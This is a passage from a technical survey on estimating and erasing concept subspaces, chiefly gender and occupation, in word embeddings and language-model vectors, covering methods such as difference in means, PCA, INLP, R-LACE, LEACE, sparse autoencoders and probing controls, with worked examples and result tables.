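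A two-dimensional example shows how much this can change the answer. Suppose the concept lies along the first axis and three pairs have the differences (1.0, 0.2), (0.8, −0.1) and (0.9, 1.1). A word in the third pair has another meaning, which adds a large component along the second axis. The mean difference is (0.9, 0.4), which lies at 24 degrees to the first axis. For the principal component, the sums of squares are 2.45 on the first axis and 1.26 on the second, and the sum of products is 1.11, so the angle is

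½ arctan( 2 × 1.11 / (2.45 − 1.26) ) = 31 degrees

Subtracting the mean leaves differences of (0.1, −0.2), (−0.1, −0.5) and (0, 0.7), which come almost entirely from the third pair's second meaning.

| Angle to the concept's true axis | All three pairs | Without the third pair |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the differences | 24° | 3° |
| First component, uncentred | 31° | 4° |
| First component after subtracting the mean difference | 88° | 56° |
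| Mean, each difference scaled to length 1 first | 18° | 2° |
| First component, uncentred, scaled to length 1 first | 17° | 2° |

The uncentred component does worse than the mean here because PCA weights each difference by its squared length. The contaminated difference is the longest and accounts for 54% of the total squared length. Scaling every difference to length 1 removes this extra weight, but dropping the contaminated pair helps far more.

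The first component accounts for 84% of the sum of squares even though it points 31 degrees away from the concept, so the variance explained does not reveal the error. Comparing each difference with the mean of the other two gives cosines of 0.94, 0.75 and 0.68. This ranks the third pair last, but with so few pairs, the bad one also makes the second look suspicious.

A principal component has no inherent sign, so researchers have to choose one, for example by requiring woman − man to have a positive projection onto it.

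### Classifier weights

Logistic regression fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that

P(y = 1 | x) = σ(w·x + b)

matches the labels as well as possible, with the same σ as in skip-gram training. The concept direction is w scaled to length 1. With more than two classes, each class has its own weight vector, and the subspace is their span.

Estimating the direction with a linear classifier works best with many examples. With 20 seed words in 300 dimensions, the classifier can almost always separate the groups perfectly, even if the words are labelled at random. Many weight vectors then fit equally well, and which one the software returns depends on its penalty for large weights. A related classifier, the support vector machine (SVM), picks the direction with the widest gap between the groups. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that only the vectors at the edges of the groups determine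 this direction, while every vector contributes to an average.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) gets its weights from a formula. It assumes that each class is Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, S_w, and for two classes it gives

w ∝ S_w⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

For k classes, the subspace is spanned by the leading eigenvectors of S_w⁻¹S_b, where S_b is the covariance of the class averages. At most k − 1 of these eigenvectors are informative. The method's weakness is estimating S_w, which has 45,150 separate entries in 300 dimensions. A small seed set has too little data to do this without strong simplifying assumptions.

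Multiplying by S_w⁻¹ can change the direction considerably. Suppose the means of two groups differ by δ = (1, 0.8), and within each group both coordinates have variance 1 and covariance 0.8. The difference in means lies at 39 degrees to the first axis, but S_w⁻¹δ = (1, 0), so LDA returns the first axis. Both directions are correct. The groups differ on the second coordinate, but only because it is correlated with the first, so a classifier that already has the first coordinate gains nothing from the second.

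The classifier's direction is the better choice for predicting the concept in new vectors, but the wrong one for describing how the groups differ or for removing that difference. Deleting the first coordinate still leaves the averages 0.8 apart on the second, and a new classifier can use that gap.

### Many classes

Averages can also be used with more than two classes. The centroid method computes the average vector of each class, subtracts the overall average from each, and takes the leading principal components of the results. With k classes, it yields at most k − 1 directions. Leaving the overall average in adds one more direction, which reflects what the classes have in common.

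Another method uses the covariance between the vectors and the labels. Code each class j as a variable Zⱼ that equals 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. Then

Cov(x, Zⱼ) = P(Zⱼ = 1) · (μⱼ − μ)

where μⱼ is the class average and μ the overall average. Each column is a centroid's deviation multiplied by how common the class is. The full span is therefore the same as for centred centroids, but if one keeps only the leading directions, common classes have more influence. For two classes, both methods reduce to the difference in means. The covariance also works when the label is a number, such as the percentage of women in an occupation, where centroids would require cutting the scale into groups.

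### Finding a subspace by erasing it

The remaining estimators come from research on erasure. They look for a subspace whose removal leaves linear predictors unable to recover the concept.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept, and scale its weight vector w to length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every vector, replacing x with x − (x·w)w.
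3. Repeat with the new vectors until a fresh classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

The removed directions are perpendicular to one another and together span the subspace. In the correlated example above, INLP would first remove (1, 0). The averages would still differ by 0.8 on the second coordinate, so INLP would remove that too and leave nothing, although removing only δ would have been enough.

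Ravfogel and colleagues labelled 7,500 words in a GloVe embedding as male and 7,500 as female according to their projections onto the he–she direction, and added 7,500 neutral words. Removing he–she probably leaves much of the difference between the male and female words, even though it determined their labels. If the vocabulary is roughly Gaussian with covariance S, groups selected by their projection onto a direction g have averages that differ along Sg, and removing g leaves much of that difference in place. After all ten pair directions from the Google News study were removed, a linear classifier was still 80.7% accurate, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP. After 35 rounds of INLP, accuracy at telling male from female words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%.

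Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions, encoded in ways too subtle for people to list. Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the experiment using projections based on class averages. They needed one projection for two classes, or two when neutral words formed a third class, to leave a linear classifier no better at identifying gender than it was after INLP. INLP had also appeared to improve the embedding, raising its correlation with human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. The projections based on averages had no such effect, but adding random projections after them produced the same improvement. The gain was therefore unrelated to gender, and many of the directions that INLP removes may be little better than random.

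R-LACE also avoids the unnecessary rounds. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set up a contest between a predictor with weights θ and a projection P that removes k directions:

min over θ, max over P:  Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θ·Pxₙ)

The predictor tries to lower its loss ℓ, and the projection tries to raise it. For a concept with two values, the loss in full, as *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) gives it, is

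ℓ = −y log σ(θ·Px) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(θ·Px))

Projections are awkward to optimise because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches a larger set, the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. It alternates small steps for θ and P, and after each step for P it replaces P with the nearest matrix in this set.

On the GloVe data, Ravfogel and colleagues found that removing one direction reduced gender accuracy to almost 50%, while INLP had not reached chance after removing 20. Removing the principal components of the gender pairs, whether one or as many as ten, had no significant effect on accuracy. This is a stronger negative result than the 80.7% in the INLP study, but both suggest that hand-picked pairs miss most of the gender information a classifier can use.

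### LEACE

Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, replaces the contest with a formula. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under any convex loss if and only if all the classes have the same average vector. One direction follows from convexity. If the class averages are equal, any linear score has the same average in every class. Replacing every score with that average cannot increase the expected loss, so a constant guess does at least as well.

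The averages are equal exactly when the covariance with the labels is zero, by the formula for Cov(x, Zⱼ) above. Many projections make this covariance zero, and LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least in mean square. Let S be the covariance of all the vectors, K the matrix of their covariances with the labels, and W = S^(−1/2). The steps are as follows.

1. Subtract the overall average μ from x.
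2. Whiten the result by multiplying it by W, so that the data have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations.
3. Project it onto the span of the columns of WK with an ordinary orthogonal projection Q. This picks out the part that correlates with the labels.
4. Undo the whitening with W⁻¹, and subtract what comes out from x.

In one line:

r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − μ)

For a concept with two classes and a difference in means δ, this becomes

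r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀS⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀS⁻¹δ]

LEACE moves each vector along δ, the difference in means, by a distance that depends on S⁻¹δ, which is parallel to the LDA direction. It therefore combines the two estimators that disagreed in the correlated example. In that example, the formula gives (0, x₂ − 0.8x₁) if x is measured from the overall average. The projection is oblique, meaning that the vectors do not move at right angles to the subspace they land in. An orthogonal projection that removes δ erases the concept just as well, but with two groups of equal size it changes the vectors by 2.19 in mean square, compared with 2.05 for LEACE.

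LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than INLP. When Belrose and colleagues used both methods to erase 18 part-of-speech classes from BERT's internal vectors, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds and a classifier could still do better than guessing. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster than R-LACE in a test on gender.

Its guarantee holds only for the data used to compute S and K, so new data can still leak the concept. It also covers only convex losses, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still carry information about rank when the groups' averages are equal. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0, while two-thirds of the other group score −1 and one-third score 2. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing from the score. But a member of the first group outranks a member of the second two times out of three,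 and if the groups are equal in size, a threshold at −0.5 labels five-sixths of the people correctly.

According to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), LEACE requires the projection to map the concept's covariance vector to zero, and a newer method called SPLINCE also requires it to preserve the covariance with a chosen task. For example, SPLINCE could remove gender while keeping what predicts occupation. This is difficult when the two covariance vectors are nearly parallel, and impossible when they are exactly parallel.

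| Estimator | Input | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Single pair | One pair with few other senses | A quick look at a static embedding |
| Difference in means | Two groups, paired or not | The default for a concept with two poles |
| Principal components of pairs | Matched pairs or sets | Checking whether one direction is enough |
| Logistic regression | Many labelled vectors | Detecting the concept in new vectors |
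| LDA | Many labelled vectors, with a similar spread in each class | Telling many classes apart |
| Class centroids | Labelled classes | Describing how the classes are arranged |
| Covariance with labels | Classes or numerical scores | Concepts that come in degrees |
| INLP | Labelled vectors | Finding how many directions reveal the concept |
| R-LACE | Labelled vectors and a chosen k | Erasure with an orthogonal projection |
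| LEACE | Labelled vectors and a good estimate of their covariance | Erasure with the least change |

### How many dimensions

With pairs, the usual guide to the number of dimensions is the share of variance that each principal component explains. Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled their ten gender differences to length 1 and found that the first component explained most of the variance and the share dropped sharply after it. Some decline is inevitable because eigenvalues are sorted by size, so they ran the same analysis on ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions, averaged over 1,000 draws, and found a gradual decline.

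These shares are easy to predict. If n unit differences all have cosine ρ with one another, the first component explains

(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

of the total. With ten pairs and ρ = 0.5, the average that Zhang and colleagues measured for these pairs, this gives 55%. Ten random vectors give about 13%. Three pairs with the same ρ would give 67% without agreeing any better, so the random baseline must have the same number of vectors as the seed set.

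A contextual model may need more than one gender direction. In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied ELMo, a contextual model from 2018 that is now mainly of historical interest. They took 400 sentences containing words like "he" or "she", swapped the gender, and computed how the vectors of the occupation words changed. Two components of these changes stood out. In a plot of selected examples, one separated sentences about men from sentences about women, and the other separated stereotypically male occupations, such as "lawyer" and "developer", from stereotypically female ones, such as "cashier" and "nurse". A single direction would have mixed up the person's gender with the stereotype attached to the job.

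When the seeds have class labels, LEACE needs at most k − 1 dimensions for k classes, so a concept with two classes needs only one. INLP can find many more directions because a concept can be readable from many directions and still be removable through one. The number of directions needed to remove a concept is a better guide to the size of its subspace than the number that reveal it, which measures redundancy. For R-LACE, Ravfogel and colleagues advise using the smallest number of dimensions that maximises the predictor's loss. It makes sense to measure that loss on held-out data.

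The limit of k − 1 applies only to the classes in the sample. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, estimated a subspace for speaker identity in the speech model HuBERT from 1,172 speakers, then tested it on 40 new ones. A classifier identified the new speakers 60.9% of the time with 40 dimensions and 77.4% with 500. But the larger subspace also contained much more information about which sounds the speakers were making, and the error rate for predicting those sounds fell from 89.0% with 40 dimensions to 30.2% with 500. The set of occupations is also open-ended, so a subspace estimated from 28 of them may not cover others.

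### A subspace for occupations

The one-dimensional occupation direction that Dev and colleagues used is convenient, but it cannot hold the differences among dozens of jobs. For those, the best starting point is labelled biographies. The set that several of these studies used covers 28 professions and records each person's gender. The following recipe uses centroids:

1. Compute the average vector for the women in each occupation and for the men, then average the two with equal weight.
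2. Subtract the average over all occupations.
3. Put the results in a matrix and compute its principal components. With 28 occupations there are at most 27.
4. Shuffle the occupation labels, within each gender, and repeat. Keep the components that explain more than their shuffled counterparts do.

Step 1 balances women and men within each occupation. With plain averages, if women were 90% of the nurses and 15% of the surgeons, the difference between the two occupations would include 0.75 times the difference between women and men. Similarly, a gender direction computed as the average of all women minus the average of all men would include the difference between nursing and surgery. To avoid this, we subtract men from women within each occupation, then average over occupations. Ravfogel and colleagues did something similar for INLP in 2020. They trained each classifier on biographies from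 one randomly chosen profession, because gender can be unpredictable across a whole dataset but still predictable among its nurses.

Balancing removes the part of the association that arises because the sample has more female than male nurses, and leaves the part that comes from how the biographies describe people. A researcher who wants the total association should use the plain averages and report that choice.

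Static embeddings have one vector per word, so there is nothing to average within an occupation. A list of 327 occupation words will normally span all of a 300-dimensional embedding, so an "occupation subspace" built from the whole list would contain the gender direction whatever the data are like. Averaging the words within each sector, such as health, law or construction, and taking the span of those averages gives a much smaller subspace. Another option is to keep only the leading components of the list, again after comparison with random words of similar frequency.

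### Measuring the overlap with gender

The overlap between two directions is the angle between them. For larger subspaces there are several angles, known as principal angles. Let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors that span the gender subspace, and let the columns of V do the same for occupation. The singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles:

cos θᵢ = σᵢ(UᵀV)

The smallest angle is between the two closest directions, one from each subspace. The next angle is between the closest pair at right angles to those, and so on. If the gender subspace had two dimensions and the singular values were 0.6 and 0.1, the angles would be 53 and 84 degrees, so one aspect of gender would overlap substantially with occupation and the other hardly at all.

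If gender is a single direction g, there is one angle, and its cosine is the length of g's projection onto the occupation subspace:

cos θ = ‖Vᵀg‖

The projection VVᵀg is the direction within the occupation subspace closest to the gender direction g. Projecting the occupation averages onto it shows which jobs create the overlap.

A large subspace overlaps somewhat with most directions by chance. In D dimensions, the squared cosine between a random direction and a q-dimensional subspace averages q/D. For 27 dimensions out of 300, this gives a cosine of about 0.3, or an angle of 73 degrees, even when there is no association. Two random directions would typically be about 87 degrees apart.

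Even 73 degrees is too high a baseline, because real embeddings do not spread evenly over their dimensions. In the Google News embedding, the cosines between random word differences have a standard deviation of 0.09, as expected in a space of about 120 dimensions. A random direction in such a space would make an angle of roughly 62 degrees with a 27-dimensional subspace. The safest baseline is the set of angles measured for many directions computed from random word pairs or shuffled gender labels.

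Some authors report a dot product instead. Aboagye and colleagues obtained 0.029 for gender and pleasantness. They did not scale the two difference vectors to length 1, so the dot product depends on their lengths, and a small value does not necessarily mean a weak association. A standard association test on the same words gave 0.61, on a scale from about −2 to 2.

The estimator also affects the overlap. Naowarat and colleagues estimated a profession subspace in BERT, removed it, and tried to predict gender from what was left. Removing the LEACE subspace raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%, but removing the subspace from logistic regression didn't raise it. Any claim about overlap should therefore name the estimator, and preferably hold for more than one.

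### Without labels

All the methods so far need someone to choose the concept in advance. Unsupervised methods use only the vectors. The oldest is PCA on a whole vocabulary, but it finds the directions along which the vectors vary most, and those may not include one for a particular concept.

Sparse autoencoders are the main current alternative for language models. They rewrite each internal vector x as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

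z = TopK(Ex + b),  x̂ ≈ Dz + c

The matrices E and D and the constant vectors b and c are learned together so that the reconstruction x̂ is close to x. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column of D is a candidate concept direction. A person or another model interprets a column by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for a common theme.

When labels are available, simple supervised directions have usually detected concepts better than unsupervised ones. *AxBench* (2025) compared methods on 500 concepts, using synthetic texts that did or did not contain each one. The difference in means, a linear classifier and a newer supervised method called ReFT-r1 performed best, with no significant difference among them. Ordinary sparse autoencoder features did significantly worse than five supervised methods, and PCA did poorly, though better than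 chance. Part of the problem for autoencoders was finding the right feature, since they came close to the best methods when labelled examples were used to choose it.

More recent work partly defends autoencoders. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform simple baselines at steering, which is a different task from detection. On detection, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) found that supervised and unsupervised autoencoders both reconstructed sentence vectors well, but the unsupervised ones matched a list of known concepts less closely, as expected, since nothing in their training mentions those concepts.

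A more basic reason, as *Position* (2025) points out, is that an autoencoder's code is a lossy version of the original vector, so it contains less information for predicting any given concept. *Position* concludes that autoencoders are better suited to discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for. For example, they might reveal an unexpected difference between the biographies of women and men, which a researcher could then define with a seed set and measure with the difference in means.

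However, the features in a dictionary depend partly on its size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) shows that larger dictionaries add concepts that smaller ones missed, but may also learn narrower, composite features. For example, a small dictionary might have one feature for medical staff, while a large one has separate features for nurses in hospitals and doctors on television. The number of features is therefore a poor guide to the number of concepts in the model.

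The approaches can also be combined. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) concerns software that grades the speech of language learners. It warns that a classifier's direction may mix the intended concept with correlated factors, especially in large models, whose concept directions overlap. To test whether the sparse code z gives cleaner directions, the study trains classifiers on z as well as on the original vectors. A classifier on z still needs labels, but a person can inspect the features it uses one at a time and see, for example, whether a supposed gender direction relies heavily on a feature for nursing.

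## Testing whether the subspace holds the concept and nothing else

Every estimator returns a subspace, even if someone shuffles the labels first. A good subspace should let a classifier predict the concept from inside it but not from outside it, and should hold little information about other concepts. Naowarat and colleagues turned these requirements into four measures. They split each vector into the part inside the subspace and the remainder, then train linear classifiers on both. For a gender subspace, with profession as the other concept, the measures are:

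| Measure | Calculation | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy for gender inside the subspace | Accuracy with the full vectors | Accuracy of always guessing the most common gender |
| Leakage | Accuracy for gender outside it | Accuracy of always guessing | Accuracy with the full vectors |
| Purity | Error rate for profession inside it | Error rate of always guessing | Error rate with the full vectors |
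| Interference | Error rate for profession outside it | Error rate with the full vectors | Error rate of always guessing |

Purity and interference are both error rates, but high purity is good and high interference is bad. The scores mean little without their limits. For example, if guessing is right 53.5% of the time and predictions from the full vectors are right 99.1% of the time, a leakage of 58.6% means that the removal has eliminated 89% of the advantage over guessing.

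Naowarat and colleagues also estimate the subspace on one part of the data, train the classifiers on another and compute the scores on the rest. Earlier studies of erasure often used the same data for the first two steps, which guarantees that LEACE shows no leakage.

### Gender and profession in BERT

Naowarat and colleagues applied the measures to the biographies, which cover 28 professions and two genders, and represented each biography with one BERT vector. All figures are percentages.

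| Subspace and measure | Random directions | Logistic regression | LDA | Covariance with labels | LEACE | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: retention | 60.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| Gender: leakage | 99.1 | 98.7 | 99.0 | 58.6 | 58.6 | 53.5 |
| Gender: purity | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Gender: interference | 25.3 | 25.5 | 25.3 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 25.3 |
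| Profession: retention | 53.4 | 77.7 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| Profession: leakage | 74.3 | 63.8 | 63.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Profession: purity | 4.6 | 13.5 | 26.6 | 0.8 | 26.6 | 46.5 |
| Profession: interference | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 15.2 | 15.1 | 0.9 |

The subspaces found by logistic regression and LEACE both retain gender completely. But after the regression subspace is removed, a new classifier still identifies gender 98.7% of the time, so nearly all the information is also available outside that subspace. BERT's vectors probably encode gender redundantly because a biography mentions it many times through names and pronouns, so no single direction is "the" gender direction. Angles between gender and profession computed from regression weights may differ from those computed from class averages, and high retention would not reveal the problem.

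Some columns share numbers, which follows from the algebra. The part of a vector that LEACE extracts depends only on the vector's LDA coordinates, so LEACE and LDA have the same retention and purity. LEACE removes the span of the covariance with the labels, as the plain covariance method does. Two linear maps that send the same directions to zero leave a linear classifier the same information, so these two methods should have the same leakage and interference, apart from small differences in training the classifiers.

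The profession subspace overlaps with gender, and interference shows this better than purity does. A classifier using only the LEACE subspace for profession gets gender wrong 26.6% of the time, compared with 46.5% for guessing, so the subspace contains some gender information. But the error is only 4.6% with random directions, so almost any subspace of this size contains gender information, and most contain more than the LEACE subspace. In the interference test, removing the LEACE subspace raises the error for gender to 15.1%, while removing random directions leaves it at 0.9%. Part of the overlap may come from the unequal numbers of women and men in each profession, since the estimate did not balance them.

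The gender subspace shows almost no sign of the same overlap. Its purity is perfect, and removing it barely affects predictions of profession. But one dimension cannot hold 28 professions, and removing it has little effect when other directions carry similar information, so a test of whether two concepts overlap should measure in both directions. The random gender subspace also has perfect scores for purity and interference, but only because it contains almost nothing.

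### Leakage on new data

LEACE's gender leakage was 58.6% on new biographies, which its guarantee does not cover. This is about five points above guessing. The gap was larger in BERT models fine-tuned to classify professions, where gender leakage reached 68.5% and profession leakage 38.0%, compared with 53.5% and 30.0% for guessing. In those models, a random subspace retained profession as well as the full vectors did, at 84.1%. High retention is therefore informative only if a random subspace of the same size retains less.

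In the speech model HuBERT, Naowarat and colleagues estimated a LEACE subspace for speaker identity from 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others. The subspace retained 48.9%, compared with 79.9% for the full vectors, and leaked 54.4%, compared with 2.7% for guessing. When they estimated the subspace on the speakers used to train the classifiers, leakage fell to chance. For speech sounds, which had the same 39 categories in all parts of the data, the subspace retained 82.6% out of a possible 87.8% but still leaked 29.6%. Removing the speaker subspace hardly affected the recognition of speech sounds, so separating the two concepts was easier than capturing either one completely.

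### When the probe learns the task itself

All four measures depend on probing classifiers, which are trained to predict a property from a model's vectors while the model stays fixed. A sufficiently flexible probe can succeed with any vectors that identify the input, by memorising which inputs have which labels. So a probe's success doesn't prove that the vectors encode the property, though it is usually taken to.

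Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict 45 part-of-speech categories from ELMo's vectors. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it the same in every sentence. These categories have no linguistic basis, so a probe can only learn them by memorising each word's category. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

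| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same network with 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large network look equally good on the real task, but the network can memorise random labels almost as well as it learns real ones. Making the network much smaller reduced this memorisation. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes, randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but it did not help.

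Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer of a model looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words, which helps a probe memorise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the ideal control probe simply memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its prompt-based method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, although other tests showed the opposite. The vectors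 contain the identity of the word, though not its random label, and a language model may be good at using that identity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels given the vectors, which penalises a probe for being complicated as well as for being wrong. According to the paper, this measure does not need the careful tuning that selectivity does.

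For gender, the right control depends on the data. With static embeddings, it is easy to test the probe only on new words, so that memorising individual words doesn't help. With biographies, the more serious shortcut is occupation. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, where 90% of the nurses and 15% of the surgeons are women. A probe that detects only occupation will get gender right 87.5% of the time.

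Shuffling the gender labels within each occupation gives a suitable control. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use occupation, so any extra accuracy on the real labels must come from something else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this design. Its probes predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so the control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

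### What removing a subspace guarantees

Bolukbasi and colleagues removed gender from word embeddings in two steps. They first neutralised every word that isn't gendered by definition by subtracting its projection onto the gender direction. They then equalised pairs such as "guy" and "gal", adjusting them so that they differ only along that direction. This makes every neutralised word equally close to both words in a pair. They did not prove that the result matches what training on unbiased text would produce.

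Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved it for the first step, under certain conditions. Let M be the table that the embedding program factorises, which for SGNS is PMI minus a constant. For a set S of word pairs, they call a word w unbiased if

M(w, x) = M(w, y) for every pair (x, y) in S

For the pair man–woman, this means that swapping the word's entries for "man" and "woman" would change nothing. Now let B be the span of all the differences x − y, and replace each word vector outside the set with

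w_d = w − (projection of w onto B)

The theorem is that the table rebuilt from these new vectors and the original context vectors is unbiased for every pair in S. The proof needs only two steps. If x_c and y_c are the context vectors of x and y, and the factorisation is exact, then

M(w, x) − M(w, y) = w·(x_c − y_c)

If the context vectors are also a constant λ times the word vectors, the right-hand side equals λ w·(x − y). This is zero for w_d, because w_d is perpendicular to every difference in B.

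Real embeddings satisfy these conditions only approximately, because the factorisation is not exact in a few hundred dimensions and context vectors are not simply scaled copies of word vectors. The theorem also requires keeping the vectors at their original length and removing the full span of the differences, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1 and removed one principal component. If the differences for ten pairs have an average cosine of 0.5 with one another, about 45% of their total squared length lies outside that component. Equalising restores neutrality for the pairs it adjusts, but it does so by changing their vectors.

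Even if every condition holds, the guarantee applies only to the pairs in S. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of removing man–woman and then looking at policeman–policewoman, which is not in S. Suppose man − woman = (1, 0), policeman − policewoman = (0.8, 0.6), and the vector for "detective" is (0.5, 0.5). The inner product of "detective" with the police difference is 0.7. Removing the first axis changes "detective" to (0, 0.5), which makes it neutral between "man" and "woman" but leaves an inner product of 0.3 with the police difference. If λ is 1, these inner products are differences in PMI, so the vectors imply that "detective" is 2.0 times as likely to occur near "policeman" as near "policewoman" before the removal, and 1.35 times as likely after it.

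The theorem also treats legitimate and stereotyped associations alike. "Queen" is as biased as "nurse" by its definition, so someone still has to decide which words should keep their gender associations.

### Recovering gender after removal

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender information remains in embeddings after attempts to remove it. They used the Google News embedding after neutralising and equalising, and a variant of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in the last coordinate so that users can drop it. They excluded words that are gendered by definition and labelled the rest by which way they leaned along the he–she direction in the ordinary embedding.

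In one test they took the 500 words that had originally leaned most towards each gender and clustered them into two groups without using the gender labels. In another they took the 2,500 words that had leaned most towards each gender, trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 and tested it on the rest. They also counted how many of each profession's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and correlated this count with the profession's original lean.

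| Test | Google News, original | Google News, gender removed | GloVe, standard | GloVe, gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation for professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Removing one coordinate out of 300 leaves most similarities between words almost unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which were also closer to "she" before the removal. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that their theorem may explain the result, since neutrality on a few pairs does not extend to the rest of the vocabulary. The way the words were chosen also contributes, because groups selected by their projection onto a direction usually differ in other directions too, as the previous section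 showed.

This makes it harder to say what the classifier recovered. The most extreme female words include "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most extreme male ones include "rookie" and "training camp". A classifier could separate many of these words by topic, with no other information about gender. To find out how much this matters, one could choose an arbitrary direction, take the most extreme words at each end, remove the direction and run the same tests. If those words are also easy to separate, the figures for gender are less remarkable.

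Whether a word is linked to gender directly or through sport matters less to someone using the embedding. Gonen and Goldberg argue that discrimination is more likely to come from links among stereotyped words than from links to "he" and "she". A program that sorts CVs could learn from past decisions to favour words associated with men through either kind of link.

### Is the concept linear at all?

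Removing one direction might fail to remove gender because gender spans more than one, or because no flat subspace contains it. *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (Vargas and Cotterell, 2020) tested the second possibility by replacing the PCA of Bolukbasi and colleagues with kernel PCA, which finds principal components after mapping the vectors into a much larger space. A flat subspace in the larger space can correspond to a curved surface in the original one. Kernel PCA doesn't have to compute the mapping explicitly, because a kernel function gives the inner products directly.

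They repeated the classifier test on the 5,000 words after removing gender with ordinary PCA and with three kernels.

| Classifier accuracy | Original | Ordinary PCA | RBF kernel | Sigmoid kernel | Laplace kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 97.4% | 70.2% | 71.6% | 71.5% | 72.0% |
| GloVe | 97.8% | 75.7% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 91.4% |

The curved versions did no better, and the Laplace kernel did much worse on GloVe. Other tests gave similar results, including some with polynomial kernels up to degree four. Vargas and Cotterell conclude that a linear subspace is a suitable assumption for gender, but note that a different nonlinear method might work better.

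Both methods used the same small set of gender pairs to learn what to remove, so the comparison shows only that fitting a curved subspace to those pairs does not help. It does not show that the subspace contains all the gender information, because the classifier was still at least 70% accurate after every method, where guessing would give 50%.

"Linear" can also mean either that a linear classifier can separate two classes or that the direction from one class to the other is consistent. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes the two. Suppose men's biographies are at (0, 0) in both occupations, while women's are at (1, 1) among nurses and (1, −1) among surgeons. The first coordinate separates women from men perfectly in both occupations, but the directions from men to women are perpendicular. A successful linear probe is therefore not evidence that adding one vector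 would change gender in the same way for every occupation.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that any claim of linearity needs to specify the model, the place in the model, the definition of the concept and the dataset. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) holds that language models almost certainly don't encode every concept along its own universal direction, but finds abundant evidence that a direction approximates some concepts well.

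### Nonlinear erasure

A nonlinear probe can still recover a lot of information about a concept after linear erasure. LEACE makes the average vectors of women's and men's biographies equal, but the two groups can still differ in spread. Suppose the groups are equally large and Gaussian along some direction, both with a mean of 0, but with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Logistic regression gives this direction no weight because the means are equal. The best single cutoff is right only 62% of the time, but a rule that assigns values further than about 1.57 from zero to the more spread-out group is right 74% of the time.

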